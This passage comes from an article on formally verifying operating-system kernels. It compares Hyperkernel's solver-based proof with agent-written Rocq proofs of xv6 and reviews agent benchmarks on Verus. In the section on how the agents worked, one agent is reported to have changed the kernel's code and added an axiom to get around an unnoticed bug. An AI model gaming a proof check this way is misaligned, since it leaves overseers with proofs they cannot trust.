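The trick works only because the distance is a multiple of 360. In 8-bit arithmetic, for instance, M is 165. For a distance of 720, the product is 90 × 165 = 14,850, which wraps around to 2, the correct result of 720 / 360. The agents had to prove that the trick works in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Who did the work

The development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,000 of them, and agents running in Claude Code wrote the rest. The total comes to 240 lines per line of kernel code, compared with about 20 for seL4. It includes a new framework and the proofs of user programs, but the 725,000 lines specific to the kernel still come to 109 per line of kernel code. Checking everything takes 81 minutes on 24 cores.

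Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed about 6,000 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. In a typical prompt, they asked the agent to finish the proof of a named function, and they used the long ones to settle design questions. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time. Even if both worked on it full time, the project took under seven person-months, far less than seL4's proof.

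That comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than it should. The project began with an existing logic library (Iris) and an existing processor model. Its two researchers had also spent years verifying file systems, and Kaashoek is one of xv6's authors. A team without these advantages might need much longer.

The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at choosing abstractions. Their first specifications for the file system described the raw contents of disk blocks, which made every proof long and fragile. The researchers made them describe inodes (the file system's records of individual files), directories and a directory tree instead, and the agents could then finish.

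Agents given an unclear goal sometimes kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. The researchers usually discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal, which in three cases took three attempts. One agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it hadn't noticed. Another spent two days redesigning a proof about the disk cache. Two other agents then reviewed its plan about ten times in a few hours, and it finished the proof in about two more hours.

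### The bugs and what they have in common

The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in grep, a program that searches text. Four of the kernel bugs were in the file system, three in locking or interrupt handling, two in the handling of processor features, and one in the kill system call.

One of the processor bugs could make a process run another program's code. A RISC-V core may keep recently used instructions in a cache that doesn't update when memory changes. If xv6 loaded a new program where an old one had been, the core could keep executing the old instructions. The emulator people normally use to run xv6 doesn't behave this way, so ordinary testing there wouldn't have revealed the bug. The fix was a single instruction that clears the cache.

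A call to kill process 0 marked an unused process record as killed, so some later process would die as soon as it was created. This bug broke no invariant, and the researchers noticed it only because the specification they had to write for the call looked odd.

Hyperkernel's proof would have covered, at most, a bug like the last one. The others either were in kinds of code that Hyperkernel leaves unproved or can't occur on one core with interrupts off.

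The researchers made few other changes to xv6. They stopped process numbers from overflowing and fixed the locking for the kernel's debugging messages. They also removed a command that helped students debug a frozen kernel by listing the running processes without taking locks. These changes corrected or removed unsafe code, while Hyperkernel's designers changed system calls that already worked.

### Which restrictions came from the solver

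| | Hyperkernel, 2017 | xv6, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | Redesigned to take a bounded number of steps | Ordinary Unix calls, with loops |
| Cores | One | Eight |
| Interrupts in kernel code | Off | On |
| File system | In user space, without a proof | In the kernel, with a proof |
| Code the proof covers | LLVM IR of 50 trap handlers | The whole binary, including start-up code |
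| Lines of kernel code | 7,419 | 6,657 |
| Lines of specification and proof | 1,264 | About 1.27 million, including the framework and user programs |
| Time for a full check | 15 minutes, 8 threads | 81 minutes, 24 cores |

The interface was clearly made finite to suit the solver. In xv6, dup still searches for the lowest unused descriptor, as POSIX requires. The first user process relies on this when it opens the console as descriptor 0 and then calls dup twice to get 1 and 2. The rule that Kaashoek and Zeldovich give to user programs is still a little simpler than the POSIX one. It specifies the exact number if 0, 1 or 2 is free, and otherwise guarantees only that the number is 3 or higher.

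The exec call, which Hyperkernel moves out of the kernel, is a better example of what a solver can't easily do. Exec loads a program in a loop, one page at a time, up to an address given in the program file. Every process has a special page at the top of its address space, and the kernel would crash if the loop mapped something there. A malicious file can contain an address that high, but the loop allocates a new page of physical memory at each step, so the machine would run out of memory before the loop reached the special page. A person or an agent can turn this argument into a proof by induction, while a push-button verifier would have to unroll the loop.

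Restricting the kernel to one core simplifies symbolic evaluation, but that is not the only reason for the restriction, since seL4's handwritten proof also covers only one core and mostly keeps interrupts out of the kernel. CertiKOS had shown in 2016 that an interactive proof could do without this restriction. The obstacle was therefore the human effort required rather than the logic, and agents have now reduced that effort.

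The missing proof of Hyperkernel's start-up code wasn't due to a limit of solvers, since Serval verified such code with one two years later.

The two proofs guarantee different things. Hyperkernel's proof directly states memory isolation and a full specification of each handler. For xv6, the agents also proved specifications of individual functions, but mainly as steps toward the final theorems. The researchers say the kernel's invariants imply isolation between processes, but the theorems they spell out are about file system consistency and the console.

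Users of xv6 have to trust Rocq's core checker, a script that reads the binary, and the definitions used in the theorem, instead of Z3 and a compiler's back end. The console theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus a processor model of about 21,000 lines. This is a lot to review, but it is less than 2% of the development.

### Updating the proof when xv6 changes

Almost any change to xv6's source moves code and data to new addresses in the binary, which affects even proofs about functions that haven't changed. The researchers doubt that people would be willing to repair all those proofs after every recompilation. Their agents repaired the proofs for 26 new versions of the source.

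The 25 updates with complete records took a median of 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The quickest took two minutes. The slowest took 12.2 hours because a new check in the source changed a specification and most of the kernel's addresses had shifted. Together, the 25 updates used less than 2% of the project's agent time.

These are the best figures available for proof maintenance by agents, but most of the updates were mechanical. With Serval, many such changes require no proof repair.

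Changes to the specifications or invariants took much longer. They affected many files, and the agents tended to discover the problems one at a time, in rounds of about an hour each. The agents were also better at writing new proofs than at revising old ones, and sometimes drifted back to the design they were supposed to replace. None of the 26 updates seems comparable to the seL4 change that took a person-year to prove, so it isn't known how long agents would need for a change like that.

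### Agents working with Verus

Other researchers have tested agents on Verus, where the solver still does part of the proof. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, VeruSAGE-Bench, has 849 tasks from eight verified systems. Each task contains the code and specification of one function or lemma with the proof removed. In 460 of them, the original developers had split the proof into smaller lemmas. The normal version of these tasks keeps the statements of the helper lemmas, and a harder version removes them.

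*KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives a model more information about its project. The system finds the definitions a function depends on, searches for useful lemmas, and looks up Verus's documentation when a proof fails. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on concurrent code, such as locks and queues. Some tasks leave one gap in a proof, while others remove all the selected proofs from a module at once.

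| Study and date | Tasks | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Yang and colleagues, December 2025 | 849 normal tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 revision | The same 849 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 revision | 460 without helper lemmas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% |
| Liu and colleagues, May 2026 | 359 in whole repositories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% |
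| Ribeiro and colleagues, November 2026 | 75 with one gap | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75–85% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, November 2026 | 17 whole modules | GPT-5.6 Luna | 29–47% |

The table doesn't show a trend over time because the tasks and models differ. Liu and colleagues used a model from May 2025 and counted a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The ranges for Ribeiro and colleagues cover four agent programs that used the same model, with a limit of 20 minutes per task.

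Opus 4.5 did about as well on kernels as on other systems, proving 93% of the tasks from Atmosphere and 91% of those from the NrOS page table. Atmosphere's code wasn't yet public when the tests began, so the model can't have memorized its proofs. The average task cost $13.65, or $52 without the helper lemmas, and Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars per function every time they edit it. These figures are based on token prices, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of the xv6 proof, which was done on flat subscriptions.

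Newer models also have difficulty finding the right lemmas. *SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removes a project's lemmas step by step, creating a series of increasingly hard levels for each function or lemma to prove. In November 2026, GPT-6 Sol could solve the hardest level in 52 of 60 series, with a budget of $5 per attempt. This came to only 35% of all levels, because most levels belonged to the other eight series, which were much longer and whose proofs depend on large networks of lemmas.

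Liu and colleagues also used their system on Asterinas, a general-purpose kernel written in Rust that is under active development. The system proved 23 functions in the kernel's memory-management module, CortenMM, that had no proof before, and Asterinas's developers accepted the proofs into their code. These proofs make up 21% of the module's proof code.

People still had to intervene. The system proved that 10 of 15 steps in a locking protocol preserve the invariants, and the other five had problems in their specifications. The specification for one step, which skips part of the page table, allowed the process to move beyond the range it was supposed to lock until a person added two missing conditions. In another case, a person replaced a valid proof of more than 100 lines with one of 34 lines.

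None of these studies measures how well agents repair a proof after someone changes the code. Ribeiro and colleagues call their tasks "proof repair", but the agents fill in deleted proofs while the code and specification stay fixed. Liu and colleagues did test changes to Verus itself. On 313 small programs, an older tool solved 234 with the March 2025 version of Verus but only 178 with the August version. Their own system dropped only from 254 to 251, probably because it looks up the current rules. But both systems were writing new proofs, so the test doesn't show whether they can keep up with changes to a kernel.

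### What remains of the case for solvers

Now that agents can do much of the labor that solvers were meant to save, the remaining arguments are about speed, length and trust.

Solvers still give much faster feedback. Atmosphere's developers can check their kernel in 15 seconds, while xv6's proof takes over an hour on a bigger machine. Fast feedback matters to agents as well as people, since both learn from failed attempts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had agents work continually to make the xv6 proof faster to check. They later had an agent translate it from Rocq to Lean, which halved its length and made checking about five times faster, so the gap may narrow.

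Proofs for solvers are also much shorter. Atmosphere has 3.3 lines of specification and proof per line of code, compared with 109 for the kernel part of the xv6 proof. Length matters mainly when people read the proofs, as Asterinas's developers do before accepting them. Somebody also has to understand the invariants when the design changes.

A proof assistant leaves kernel designers free to use loops, locks and ordinary Unix calls. Its small core is also easier to trust than Z3, though solvers that produce checkable proofs, such as Sundance, could reduce this advantage.

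Explicit proofs are also less prone to proof instability. To save checking time, the xv6 agents often replaced Rocq's automatic search with fully written-out steps, which most people would find tedious to write. In Verus, by contrast, an agent can't easily tell what the solver will prove by itself. Sonnet 4.5 often added steps that Verus didn't need, and its successful proofs had a median of 24 lines, compared with nine for the human-written proofs.

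The choice therefore depends on the kernel. It is now hard to justify redesigning a conventional kernel like xv6 for a push-button proof just to avoid the cost of having an agent write one. A small security monitor often has a finite interface already, and its developers can recheck it in minutes after a routine change, without an agent.
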